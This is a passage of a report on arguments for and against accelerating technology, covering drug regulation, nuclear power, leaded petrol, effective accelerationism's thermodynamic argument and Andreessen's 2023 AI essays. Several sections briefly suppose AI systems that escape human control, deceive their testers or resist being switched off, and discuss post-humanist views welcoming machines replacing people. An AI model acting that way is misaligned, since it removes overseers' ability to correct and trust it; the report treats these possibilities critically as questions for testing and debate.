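The law probably had a substantial effect, though smaller than Peltzman claimed. The number of new American drugs roughly halved relative to Britain, where companies faced similar scientific problems under looser rules. In 1974 a senior FDA official, Richard Crout, conceded that American standards were delaying some useful drugs, which the agency had earlier denied. Peltzman's figures give less support to the idea that companies captured the regulator. He found it hard to explain the law as a way to protect the industry from competition, although it had not hurt the industry either.

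At a Senate hearing in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson told Peltzman that he had no case unless he could name one valuable medicine that Americans lacked. Peltzman answered that he was not a pharmacologist and that his analysis was partly about drugs that nobody had developed. But he mentioned practolol, a heart drug on sale in Britain. It later turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975. One bad example doesn't refute a statistical argument, but it shows how hard it is to tell at the time which delays cause deaths.

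Thalidomide's American maker handed out more than 2.5 million tablets to about 1,200 doctors as an experiment, and ten babies were born deformed. There would have been many more if Kelsey had approved the drug. This is strong evidence for testing a drug's safety before it goes on sale and for controlling experiments on patients, but weak evidence for the new requirement to prove that drugs work, which thalidomide might have met as a sedative. Kelsey stopped thalidomide under the old rules, and an article for the Cato Institute (2024) cites drug researchers who believe that even the 1962 rules would not have kept it out.

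The FDA has since become faster. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that more than half of the new products approved between 1980 and 2022 had used a quicker route or a special status, such as the one for rare-disease drugs. The arthritis drug Oraflex went through a fast track in 1982, but its maker withdrew it after it proved toxic to 61 British and 11 American patients. By contrast, Mulligan (2022) concludes in *Peltzman Revisited* that the accelerated approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

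A better regulator would adjust the standard of evidence to the disease. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* reports that trials usually allow a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass. Weighing that error against the error of rejecting a drug that works would raise the figure to between 24 and 28% for pancreatic cancer, because patients who will soon die have little to lose from a useless drug.

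### Nuclear power

Optimists often cite nuclear power as a technology that excessive caution held back. Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.03, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. If safety rules made reactors so expensive that power companies burned coal instead, those rules led to more deaths.

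The Congressional Budget Office (2008), in *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity*, reported that 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times their original estimates. Regulation's role in the rising costs is harder to establish. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, traced more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as the supervision of workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of that increase.

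Some of the soft costs may come from regulation, since a rule that changes during construction leaves workers idle while engineers redraw the plans. Lightly regulated reactors might have had a higher death rate than heavily regulated ones. But coal's death rate is so much higher than nuclear power's that looser rules might well have saved lives even if they had made reactors several times more dangerous. This is a good argument against those particular rules, and also an argument for stricter regulation of coal.

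### Leaded petrol and the ozone layer

Governments treated leaded petrol roughly as Thierer recommends treating new technology. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Several workers who made the compound died in 1924. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General then found no good grounds for a ban and asked for more research, which the industry largely controlled for the next four decades. American regulators began to cut the lead in petrol in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

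*Half of US Population Exposed to Adverse Lead Levels in Early Childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that lead, mainly from petrol, lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 each on average. People eventually discovered and corrected the mistake, but too late for the children who had already breathed the lead. Those who profited from leaded petrol also had a lot of influence over whether anyone found evidence against it.

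Midgley also helped develop chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosols. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would destroy the high-altitude ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before researchers had firmly established what caused the hole, and have since phased out about 99% of the substances it covers. The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projects that Antarctic ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2066.

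This use of the weak precautionary principle worked, though conditions were unusually favourable because only a few companies made the gases and they could develop substitutes. But if governments had waited for the kind of proof that optimists often demand, the damage would have grown for longer, and it would have been slow to reverse because the gases stay in the atmosphere for decades.

### How much innovators keep

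Optimists also argue that the gains from technology go mostly to customers. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. He compared productivity growth with companies' profits above a normal return on investment. Those profits would have been far larger if innovators had kept most of the gains. Instead, competitors copied the innovations and prices fell, so customers received nearly all the benefit.

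In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used Nordhaus's estimate that companies capture little of the value of their innovations to argue that technology is inherently generous. The estimate is an average across most of the private economy, so it doesn't show that any particular invention is worth having. Nordhaus also measured value by productivity, without subtracting harms such as pollution, so lead in petrol would count as a gain if it made engines more efficient. The estimate suggests that companies have too little incentive to innovate, which is a reason to subsidise research. But companies may also pay for little of the harm they do, which is a standard reason to regulate them.

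### Stagnation and progress studies

By the 2010s some optimists thought the damage was already visible across the economy. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that Americans had used up the "low-hanging fruit" of earlier growth, including the great inventions of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The investor Peter Thiel similarly argued that year, in "The End of the Future", that computers had improved rapidly but transport and energy had hardly advanced. He put much of the blame on regulation, which had left software alone and restricted nearly everything physical.

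Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) published the best-known figures supporting the worry in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They treat growth from ideas as the number of researchers multiplied by each researcher's productivity. They found that doubling computer chip density about every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity was halving about every 13 years.

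These findings fit Cowen's explanation better than Thiel's, because research productivity also fell steeply in chip design, which is among the least regulated parts of the physical economy. The findings also give optimists a reason to want AI. If each advance needs ever more researchers, a machine that could do research would be more valuable than almost any other invention.

Cowen and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, proposed a remedy in "We Need a New Science of Progress", which *The Atlantic* published in July 2019. They called for a field, progress studies, to investigate why some places and institutions produce so many more advances than others. It would be closer to medicine than to biology, since it would try to improve matters as well as understand them. Historians and economists objected that they had long been studying these questions. But the name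 attracted writers and donors, and in April 2020 Collison and Cowen helped start Fast Grants, which promised scientists working on Covid a decision within 48 hours.

Progress studies was less hostile to government than Thierer's book, since many of its supporters wanted more public money for science and better ways of spending it. It also drew on people who would later disagree about AI. Michael Nielsen, whose doubts about AI were growing around this time, had argued in a 2018 article with Collison that science was yielding less for the money spent on it.

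### Mistakes that people can survive

Trial and error works when people survive the error, notice it and can still change course. Thierer assumes all three conditions when he writes that problems can be "addressed later". Most of the cases above meet the first. Thalidomide was a catastrophe for thousands of families, but doctors stopped prescribing it and governments changed their laws.

The approval decision worked out earlier shows how much depends on the size of the worst outcome. If a defective drug would kill *D* people, approving it at once is the better choice only when the probability of a defect is below

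2,000 / (2,000 + *D*).

Suppose a new product would save 2,000 lives if it is safe and cause 5,000 deaths if it is not. Approving it saves lives on average if the probability of harm is below about 29%, so a 10% risk is acceptable. If the product could cause 50,000 deaths instead, the limit is under 4%, and a regulator facing the same 10% risk should wait. Optimists complain that officials overestimate the probability of harm or ignore the lives the product would save. Neither complaint does much to justify approval when the possible death toll is vast and nobody can withdraw the product.

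Nielsen argues that some discoveries might be dangerous in this way no matter what other defences people had built. His extreme example, which he thinks implausible, is a cheap method of making a large black hole on Earth. The only protection against it would be to suppress the science that led to it. In 1955, von Neumann worried that technology's effects were beginning to cover the whole planet, so that people could no longer absorb rapid change by spreading into new territory.

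In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem with waiting until a technology's dangers are clear. When a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built industries and habits around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. The strong precautionary principle therefore requires knowledge that nobody has early on. Permissionless innovation depends on people being able to correct harms later, when they may no longer have enough control to do so.

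Collingridge advised people to expect their decisions to be wrong, and to prefer technologies whose faults appear early and are cheap to correct. He later used nuclear power as an example of the opposite. Reactors are large, take years to build and tie up a lot of money, so their builders make few attempts and learn slowly from each one.

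## Effective accelerationism and its argument from physics, 2022 to 2023

Thierer and the founders of progress studies defended innovation with evidence from history and economics. In 2022 a few pseudonymous Twitter users added an argument from physics. They claimed that the laws of thermodynamics favour civilisations that grow and use more energy, and that people should help this process along. They called their movement effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack").

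### How the movement began

The movement grew out of late-night conversations during the Covid pandemic on Twitter Spaces, a feature for live group calls. The participants mostly knew each other by their Twitter names. One called himself Beff Jezos, after Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. Nadia Asparouhova reports in *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, 2024) that many participants worked for large technology companies, found the bureaucracy frustrating and used false names to avoid trouble at work.

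The founders gave their account in early 2023, in a conversation that diyhpl.us transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). Jezos and another user, bayeslord, had started by talking at three or four in the morning to between five and twenty people. Jezos credited the name to a third user, Zesty. The name parodied effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members worry about existential risk from AI. Jezos announced e/acc in May 2022 in a tweet that he later admitted was partly a joke. The same month he, bayeslord, Zesty and a fourth pseudonymous user introduced it in a newsletter.

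They had serious motives too. A 2019 paper by Nick Bostrom had alarmed bayeslord. In it, Bostrom suggested that some future invention might make it easy for small groups to destroy civilisation, and that preventing this would take extremely effective policing and global government. Bostrom was describing what safety would require if his hypothesis were true, but bayeslord read the paper as a recommendation. By early 2022, bayeslord thought that people who feared AI were gaining enough money and influence to act on it. Jezos was more concerned about morale. He said talented friends had become depressed after reading too many predictions of doom, and he wanted an ideology in which engineers were the heroes.

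Bayeslord said they had been too busy to write long rebuttals, so they published short principles instead, which left critics little to attack. Supporters began adding "e/acc" to their names and profiles. They included Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Marc Andreessen, who published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023.

In the recorded conversation, Andreessen asked whether his views counted as e/acc. He said that society's main problem since the 1970s had been stagnation, and that people needed more technology and economic growth. "Nailed it," Jezos replied. Andreessen had not mentioned thermodynamics, so people could evidently join the movement for reasons familiar to Cowen or Thierer. The writer Molly White argues in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that the philosophy is only a thin veneer over the technology industry's usual impulses.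 That may be true of some supporters, but Jezos at least had thought about the physics and knew the subject.

In December 2023 Forbes revealed, against his will, that he was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian theoretical physicist. The magazine had asked a forensics laboratory to compare recordings of his voice and Verdon's. Even some of Verdon's fiercest opponents condemned Forbes for exposing him. He confirmed his identity and used the attention to promote his company, Extropic, whose name recalls Max More's Extropians. Joe Lonsdale, who interviewed him for *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, says that Verdon led work on quantum deep learning at Google X, Google's experimental laboratory, before founding the "thermal computing" start-up.

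### The argument from thermodynamics

On 10 July 2022 Jezos and bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points that they described as a physics-first view of the movement. Put in order, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Matter tends to rearrange itself so as to capture energy from its surroundings. The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, energy too spread out to use).
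2. Life is matter that does this well. Living things replicate because more copies use up free energy faster, and evolution is a special case of the same process.
3. Intelligence is a quicker form of adaptation. It lets an organism find new resources within its lifetime, without waiting for its descendants to evolve.
4. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Markets direct resources to the most useful ones, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence that captures energy for civilisation's growth.
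5. A civilisation adapts fastest when it contains a lot of variety. Regulators reduce the variety, and they cannot understand so complex a system well enough to steer it.
6. People should therefore speed the process up. They should leave markets free to experiment, develop AI and spread intelligence beyond the solar system, where most of the free energy is.

Jezos and bayeslord describe this as following the "will of the universe". Verdon has also said the goal is to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use.

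Much of the case for free markets in this argument does not depend on physics. Economists had long argued that central planners lack the knowledge to run an economy. The thermodynamics is meant to show that the universe tends towards growth, so that people who want to slow down are resisting that tendency and not only an industry.

### What England's inequality means

The science behind the first step comes from the physicist Jeremy England. His *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013) derived a lower bound on the heat that something must release when it copies itself.

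He started from the fact that a process which produces a lot of entropy is very unlikely to run backwards. A bacterium often divides in two, but nobody has seen one of the new cells turn back into the sugar and oxygen that went into it. For any single microscopic path, the probability of following it divided by the probability of following it in reverse is *e*<sup>*s*</sup>, where *s* is the entropy the path adds to the surroundings.

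Now suppose that each replicator makes copies at a rate *g*, and that a new copy falls back into its original ingredients at a rate *δ*. In a very short time d*t*, the probability of copying is *g* d*t* and the probability of the reverse is *δ* d*t*. Averaging over all the microscopic paths gives

*Q*/*kT* + Δ*S* ≥ ln(*g*/*δ*).

*Q* is the average heat released in making one copy, *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Δ*S* is the change in entropy of the replicator and its ingredients, in units of *k*. The left-hand side is therefore the total entropy that making one copy produces.

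If a molecule copies itself once an hour on average and falls apart once every 1,000 hours on average, the ratio *g*/*δ* is 1,000. Since ln 1,000 is about 6.9, each copy must produce at least 6.9 units of entropy. If assembling the molecule makes its ingredients more orderly, reducing their entropy by 2 units, the process must release at least 8.9 *kT* of heat to compensate.

A second molecule copies itself just as fast and lasts just as long, but it releases 89 *kT* per copy. Both molecules satisfy the inequality, which does not favour the second. If the two used up equal amounts of fuel in separate dishes, the dishes would release about the same amount of heat, but the first would contain about ten times as many copies because the first molecule wastes less energy on each one.

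The word "exponentially" in the *Notes* probably comes from rearranging this kind of formula. If *σ* is the total entropy produced, then *g* ≤ *δe*<sup>*σ*</sup>. When *σ* is 6.9, copying can be at most 1,000 times as fast as decay, and when *σ* is 13.8, it can be up to a million times as fast. Producing more entropy therefore raises the maximum growth rate exponentially, but a replicator may grow far more slowly than the maximum. The formula also compares copying only with its own reversal, so it doesn't give the probability of a future full of factories compared with one full of forests.

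In a preprint of *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, England (2012) applied the result to an RNA molecule that researchers had bred to copy itself in about an hour. He estimated that it had to release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and experiments suggested that it released about 10. A DNA molecule copying itself in the same way and at the same speed would have to release 16, because DNA lasts far longer. The reaction cannot supply that much, so such a molecule is impossible. England thought this might help explain why RNA came before DNA in the history of life.

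Even the minimum may be uninformative about living things. Kolchinsky (2024) points out in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* that organisms normally die and leave waste, which is a separate process from turning back into their food and has its own rate. With the actual death rate of the bacterium *E. coli*, the inequality requires each division to produce at least 7.6 units of entropy. England's estimate of what a division produces is about 330 billion units, more than 40 billion times as much. Kolchinsky also argues that England's assumption that a replicator can both multiply and turn back into its ingredients at fixed rates per individual violates thermodynamics.

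The *Notes* refer to "dissipative adaptation", England's name for his later and more speculative idea that matter driven by an outside source of energy will sometimes settle into arrangements that are unusually good at absorbing energy from that source. This is closer to what Jezos and bayeslord needed, but it is a proposal about some driven systems. It doesn't establish that the whole universe tends to produce as much entropy as possible, let alone that markets or AI companies further that tendency.

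### From what happens to what people should do

Even if matter everywhere did tend to use up energy as fast as it could, it would not follow that anyone should help it do so. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that writers often move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. A reader raised the same objection in a comment on the *Notes*. He imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that she should die and return her nutrients to the soil.

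Jezos gave a partly personal answer. He said that studying physics had once made him a nihilist, since the universe might end in a cold, uniform state whatever anybody did, and that understanding the forces behind life and intelligence had pulled him out of it. This explains why the theory attracted him, but it isn't evidence that the theory is true.

A second answer is that cultures and species that grow will outcompete those that don't, so the future will belong to them whether or not others approve. But this is another prediction. If a ruthless empire were certain to conquer its peaceful neighbours, the neighbours would have reason to prepare, but that certainty would not make the empire good.

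The argument works much better with an added moral premise, such as that more intelligence or consciousness in the universe is good. The *Notes* contain something like it where Jezos and bayeslord write about what follows "if one seeks to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe". Many people would accept some version of that aim, but it has to be defended on its own merits, and physics only helps with how to achieve it. The founders of e/acc hoped that something outside human judgement would settle what was worth doing, and the young Yudkowsky made a similar mistake when he expected a superintelligence to find the answer.

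The argument also depends on what people are supposed to maximise. If the goal is to consume more energy, LED lamps are a step backwards, because they use about 15 watts to give as much light as a 100-watt incandescent bulb. If the goal is to produce entropy, a forest fire turns free energy into entropy much faster than the forest did. Jezos and bayeslord partly avoid this problem by writing that civilisation should convert energy into "utility" and become smarter as well as larger. That is more sensible, but thermodynamics has no quantity called utility, and deciding what is useful depends on human values. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, published in 2025, objects on similar grounds that liberal democracy exists to let different people flourish and has no duty to maximise entropy.

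### If it is inevitable, why urge it on?

The founders of e/acc would say that a movement to promote acceleration is needed even if the universe exponentially favours it, because the tendency is statistical and holds in the long run, while particular societies can still get stuck. Andreessen complained of fifty years of stagnation. Jezos argued that this could happen because rich societies face so little competition that they can keep cultures which hold back progress, much as a very profitable company can survive being badly run. He thought humanity would never reach the stars if pessimism became too widespread, and e/acc was meant to change the culture before that happened.

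This answer is consistent, since water flows downhill and people can still dam a river or dig a channel for it. But it concedes that resistance can work. If regulators and pessimists have slowed technology for half a century, anyone who fears AI has some reason to try to slow it. Accelerationists can't consistently tell their opponents that slowing AI is futile while warning their supporters that those opponents are about to succeed.

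Their argument about variety relies on a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher. As the *Notes* state it, a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variation in fitness within it. On this view, regulation slows improvement because it reduces variation. Jezos accepted that more variety also means more ways for things to go wrong, but thought the gains were worth it. His example was Covid, when American states tried different policies while China imposed a single one. He believed that the states had found a good compromise sooner, which is open to dispute given how many Americans died.

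Like Thierer's case for trial and error, the argument assumes that people survive their mistakes. A state that chose badly could still copy its neighbours, and Fisher's theorem concerns populations that survive while their less fit members leave fewer descendants. If one company's experiment could end civilisation, a greater variety of experiments would make that more likely.

### Nick Land and a future without people

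The word "accelerationism" is older than e/acc and has a darker history. In the 1990s the British philosopher Nick Land, at the University of Warwick, described capitalism and technology as a single process that was escaping human control. He did not think that speeding it up would serve people better. The blog Ecstatic Integration quotes a summary of Land's view in which technology's own goal is a future of ever more advanced technology "with humans becoming extinct or irrelevant". The philosopher Vincent Lê's essay *The no-human future* (2026) distinguishes Land's bleaker vision from the versions that terrorists and technologists later used as weapons.

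Others used the word "accelerationism" to mean different things. Some on the left used it for speeding up technology to get beyond capitalism. White supremacists used it for hastening the collapse of society through violence. Bohrer (2022), in *The Speed of Crisis*, argues that the violence had roots in the original philosophy, which held that history was predetermined and that people could be sacrificed to it.

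Jezos and bayeslord credit Land in a footnote with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Many of their supporters wanted none of his other ideas. In *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), Xenogothic, a blogger from the earlier accelerationist scene, mocks e/acc as accelerationism for centrists. Xenogothic reports that Tan had defended the movement by calling himself a moderate Democrat who wanted as much "human abundance" as possible, an aim Land probably wouldn't have claimed as his own.

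The *Notes* are closer to Land's views than Tan's were. Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and they contrast this with transhumanism, whose followers mostly hope to improve human beings. Some in the movement, including Jezos, consider themselves post-humanists. They believe that intelligence will have to move into non-biological forms to spread to the stars, and that working on this is among the best things anyone can do. They compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Sun orbits the Earth. They argue that humans would never have existed if every ancestral species had feared the species that branched off from it.

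This last argument has a gap. Our ancestors' extinct relatives gained nothing from our success, and they would have had good reason to object if they could have understood what was coming. Being glad that we exist doesn't oblige us to make way for whatever comes next.

The text doesn't make clear what would happen to people already alive. Moving intelligence into machines could mean copying human minds into computers, which some people would welcome, or building new minds that replace us. The founders didn't say they wanted AI to kill anyone. According to The New Atlantis, both had repeatedly said they supported work on aligning AI with human welfare, and bayeslord called it valuable "reliability engineering". Many supporters also expected competition between AI companies to keep the machines useful to people, because customers would avoid a dangerous product, but this protects people only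 as long as the companies depend on human customers.

Jezos and bayeslord were also confident that the successors would be conscious. They said that consciousness appears once an intelligence is large and complex enough, and they expected conscious intelligences to outcompete "zombie" ones, which think without experiencing anything. They offered no evidence for this. Evolution favours whatever leaves more copies, and nobody knows whether experience helps a machine do that. A galaxy of unconscious factories could use as much energy as a galaxy of happy minds, so their thermodynamic standard gives no reason to prefer the minds.

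Informal surveys from the time suggest that only a small minority of people who used the e/acc label, perhaps 15%, would have accepted the end of humanity. Whether supporters would accept it affects what could change their minds. Tan's case for AI depends on premise 4, that AI is no exception to technology's good record for people, so convincing evidence that AI was likely to kill them would give him a reason to drop that case. A consistent post-humanist might accept the same evidence and still want to go ahead, provided that the machines left behind were conscious.

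## Marc Andreessen's two essays of 2023 and their critics

Marc Andreessen defended the acceleration of AI with economic arguments and hardly mentioned thermodynamics. He had co-written Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, and co-founded the browser company Netscape. He later co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In the spring of 2023, prominent AI researchers warned publicly that AI might cause human extinction, and American politicians began to discuss regulating it. Andreessen replied that June with an essay of about 7,000 words. Rachel Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* that he wrote it because he thought a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington.

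### What intelligence is supposed to do

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) starts from the claim that more intelligent people do better in almost every part of life, from school and work to health and parenting. He argues that human intelligence also built civilisation and raised living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years, and that AI can add to that intelligence. He predicts that every child will have an endlessly patient AI tutor, that every scientist will have a tireless AI collaborator, and that generals with better advice will make fewer deadly mistakes.

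The 10,000-fold figure can't be right as an average. If a farmer 4,000 years ago lived on the equivalent of $1 a day, a 10,000-fold rise would give the average person today $3.65 million a year. Some goods, such as artificial light, have become that much cheaper. Living standards as a whole have risen less, but still enormously, and people could not have raised them without using their intelligence.

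The bigger difficulty is that intelligence helps people get whatever they are after. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, in hostile notes on Andreessen's essay, points out that countries at war often want to kill a lot of people, and better advice would help them do it. Some of the benefits of being clever, such as winning a job, also depend on being cleverer than other people, and would disappear if everyone became cleverer together.

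### The category error

Andreessen then takes up five fears about AI, beginning with extinction. He calls this fear a category error, the mistake of attributing to something a property that things of its kind cannot have. He argues that animals fight to survive because they evolved to over billions of years, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He says it has no goals and cannot decide to kill anyone because it isn't alive, and that it is no more likely to come to life than a toaster.

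Andreessen is right that there is no reason to expect a machine to inherit an animal's fear of death or urge to dominate, and films about resentful robots are poor evidence that it will. But a machine can do harm without resentment. A chess program doesn't want to win as a person does, and it will still find the move that takes your queen. The paperclip machine described earlier needs only a way to predict outcomes and a way to rank them. Without the word "want", the question is whether engineers might build a powerful system that selects actions with terrible results. Whether people would still control such a system is the point in dispute, so Andreessen can't settle it by saying that people control AI.

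Jacobs noticed that Andreessen also treats AI as more than code when he describes its benefits. Andreessen calls the AI tutor "infinitely compassionate", but a few pages later he says the machine has no inner life. He could reasonably answer that a program can behave compassionately without feeling anything, but by the same reasoning a program can behave dangerously without malice.

Some of his defenders read the argument as a claim that the language models of the time were statistical programs that would never become autonomous or creative enough to escape anyone's control. This is a better argument, but unlike the charge of a category error, it is a forecast that could turn out to be wrong as machines become more capable. *Why AI may not save the world*, by a private-equity investor who hoped AI would let people live almost indefinitely, calls Andreessen's treatment of the risks superficial.

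In April 2023 the economist Robin Hanson, who shares much of Andreessen's outlook, gave a stronger reason not to fear AI. He expected that many companies would supply many AIs, and that law and competition would push them to behave in ways customers liked. His argument works even if AIs have goals, but it assumes that courts and customers keep enough power to discipline them.

Andreessen also asks good questions about what would falsify the fear of extinction and how anyone would know that danger was near. Nobody can test extinction itself, but researchers can test the steps towards it, such as whether a system deceives its testers or resists being switched off. His own confidence needs similar tests, and he doesn't propose any.

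### Baptists and bootleggers

The economist Bruce Yandle coined "Bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983 for the odd alliances behind some regulations. In Andreessen's version, American Baptists supported the prohibition of alcohol because they sincerely believed drink was ruining society, and bootleggers gained because it removed their legal competitors. In his account of AI, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear catastrophe, and the bootleggers are company heads who would profit if licences and other barriers kept out start-ups and open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use.

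Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win, because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive. His example is American banking reform after 2008. Reformers wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but after Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, the biggest banks grew bigger. So even when the Baptists are right about the danger, the resulting law may protect the bootleggers.

This is a sound reason to read a proposed law closely. A rule that every developer must obtain an expensive licence deserves more suspicion than one that applies only to the largest companies. But the argument is a prediction about what sort of law will pass and has no bearing on whether the danger is real. Andreessen more or less accepts this, writing that identifying people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments deserve an answer on the merits. He then returns to motives, calling professional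 AI safety researchers people who are "paid to be doomers" and comparing their movement to an apocalyptic cult.

A little probability shows how much a speaker's interest matters. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and the head of an AI company says that it is. You believe he would say so with 90% probability if it were true, and with 60% probability if it were false, because the warning helps his business. By Bayes' rule, your estimate should rise to

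(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%.

If he would be equally likely to give the warning whether or not the danger is real, your estimate should stay at 10%. His interest can make his testimony uninformative, but it can't make it evidence of safety, and it doesn't affect any argument he gives that you can check for yourself.

Andreessen's firm makes money if AI companies grow, and he ends the essay by promising to back as many of their engineers as it can. He would probably have reassured readers whether or not AI was safe, so his confidence alone is weak evidence that it is. Molly White of Citation Needed remarks that Silicon Valley's philosophies keep turning out to justify their adherents' wealth. His financial interest is a fair reason to distrust his word, but it doesn't refute his arguments about drug approval or the lump of labour fallacy.

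### Speech, jobs, inequality and crime

The second fear Andreessen discusses is that AI will ruin society with hateful or false output. He takes "alignment" to mean mainly control over what AI may say. Having watched the fights over social media, he expects narrow limits on extreme content to grow into general censorship. This worry is reasonable, particularly if AI becomes the "control layer for everything in the world", as he predicts. But if it does, people also have a strong reason to care whether it does what its makers intend, which is what this report means by alignment.

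Andreessen attributes the fear that machines will destroy jobs to the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to share out. He argues that when machines make goods cheaper, customers spend the money they save on other things, which somebody has to make. Machines also make workers more productive, so employers compete for them and wages rise.

This describes the last two centuries fairly well, but it is less convincing for the case he considers next, in which machines take over all existing human labour. He expects prices to fall almost to zero and spending power to soar, but low prices help only people with some income. In October, Andreessen (2023) added in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that comparative advantage guarantees high employment, because even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. But those jobs may not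 pay a living wage. If a machine does an hour of a clerk's work for 50 cents, no employer has a reason to pay the clerk more than that. People might have to live on shares in the machines or on payments from the state, but Andreessen rejects a universal basic income because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals".

On inequality, Andreessen argues that the owner of a technology gets richest by selling it to everyone. Tesla began with an expensive sports car and used the proceeds to develop cheaper cars. He also cites Nordhaus's estimate of how little innovators keep of the value they create. But everyone can own a cheap phone while incomes remain very unequal, so wide access to AI wouldn't determine who receives the income from it.

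Andreessen shares the fifth fear, that AI will help bad people do bad things. He wants governments to enforce existing laws and to use AI for defence, an idea that the programmer Vitalik Buterin soon developed much further. He thinks a ban is hopeless because AI is maths and code and will be everywhere, "like air", so only a totalitarian world government could stop it. He is largely right about models that have already been published. But Smith observes that advancing AI takes "vast physical resources", and governments could supervise a few companies with huge data centres without monitoring every computer.

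Andreessen worries most that China will dominate AI, so he wants America to develop it as fast as possible. This assumes that whoever builds the strongest system will be able to control it. If nobody can, it matters much less who builds it first.

### The techno-capital machine

The manifesto that Andreessen published on 16 October is broader and more like a creed. He writes that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Since rich countries' populations are shrinking and resources are limited, he argues, technology is the only lasting source. In his account, markets keep this growth going. New technology lowers prices, so customers have money left to spend on new products, and that spending pays for more technology. He calls this loop the "techno-capital machine", a term he takes from Nick Land, but unlike Land he insists that it serves people.

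Andreessen says the "techno-capital machine" spirals upward forever. Fortune (2023) noted that he left out several hundred years of market crashes. A defender could reply that output has grown greatly despite them. The machine can also do harm without slowing growth. A company that sells leaded petrol still lowers prices and funds new products, even as its fuel poisons people.

Andreessen wants to put intelligence and energy into a feedback loop and drive both "to infinity". Smarter machines would find cheaper energy, which would run more machines. He proposes raising everyone's energy use to the level of rich countries, then multiplying it by 1,000.

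An average American uses energy at a rate of about 9 kilowatts, counting industry and transport. At that rate, 8 billion people would use 72 terawatts, and Andreessen's target of 1,000 times as much would be 72,000 terawatts. The Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, even if it comes from clean nuclear reactors, so the planet would have to radiate about 1.6 times as much heat as it does now. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so the Earth's absolute temperature would rise by a factor of about 1.6<sup>1/4</sup> ≈ 1.12, or some 30°C. Andreessen hopes to settle other planets and could move most of the activity there. On Earth, though, his target conflicts with his claim that the techno-capital machine and the natural environment are compatible.

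### The list of enemies

Andreessen says his enemies are ideas and institutions rather than bad people. His list includes central planning, bureaucracy, monopolies, "sustainability", "tech ethics", "existential risk" and the precautionary principle, which he thinks would have prevented nearly all progress since the discovery of fire.

In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, published in Faster, Please!, James Pethokoukis could not find a word in the manifesto to disagree with. Smith also endorsed it but argued that several of the enemies it named were necessary allies. Governments paid for the Manhattan Project and the Human Genome Project and helped create the internet. Bell Labs, part of a telephone monopoly, invented the transistor. A competent bureaucracy could approve a new power line quickly, while American environmental law lets private citizens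 delay such projects in court for years, even when the projects comply with every rule.

Smith illustrates his point about sustainability with a parable. A band of people lives on fruit and scatters the seeds, which grow into new trees. Then someone discovers how to cook the seeds. Everyone eats better for a while, but no new trees grow and eventually the people starve. They could have avoided this by giving up cooked seeds, or by learning to plant an orchard and cooking only the surplus. Smith prefers the orchard, which requires more technology and someone who notices the problem in time.

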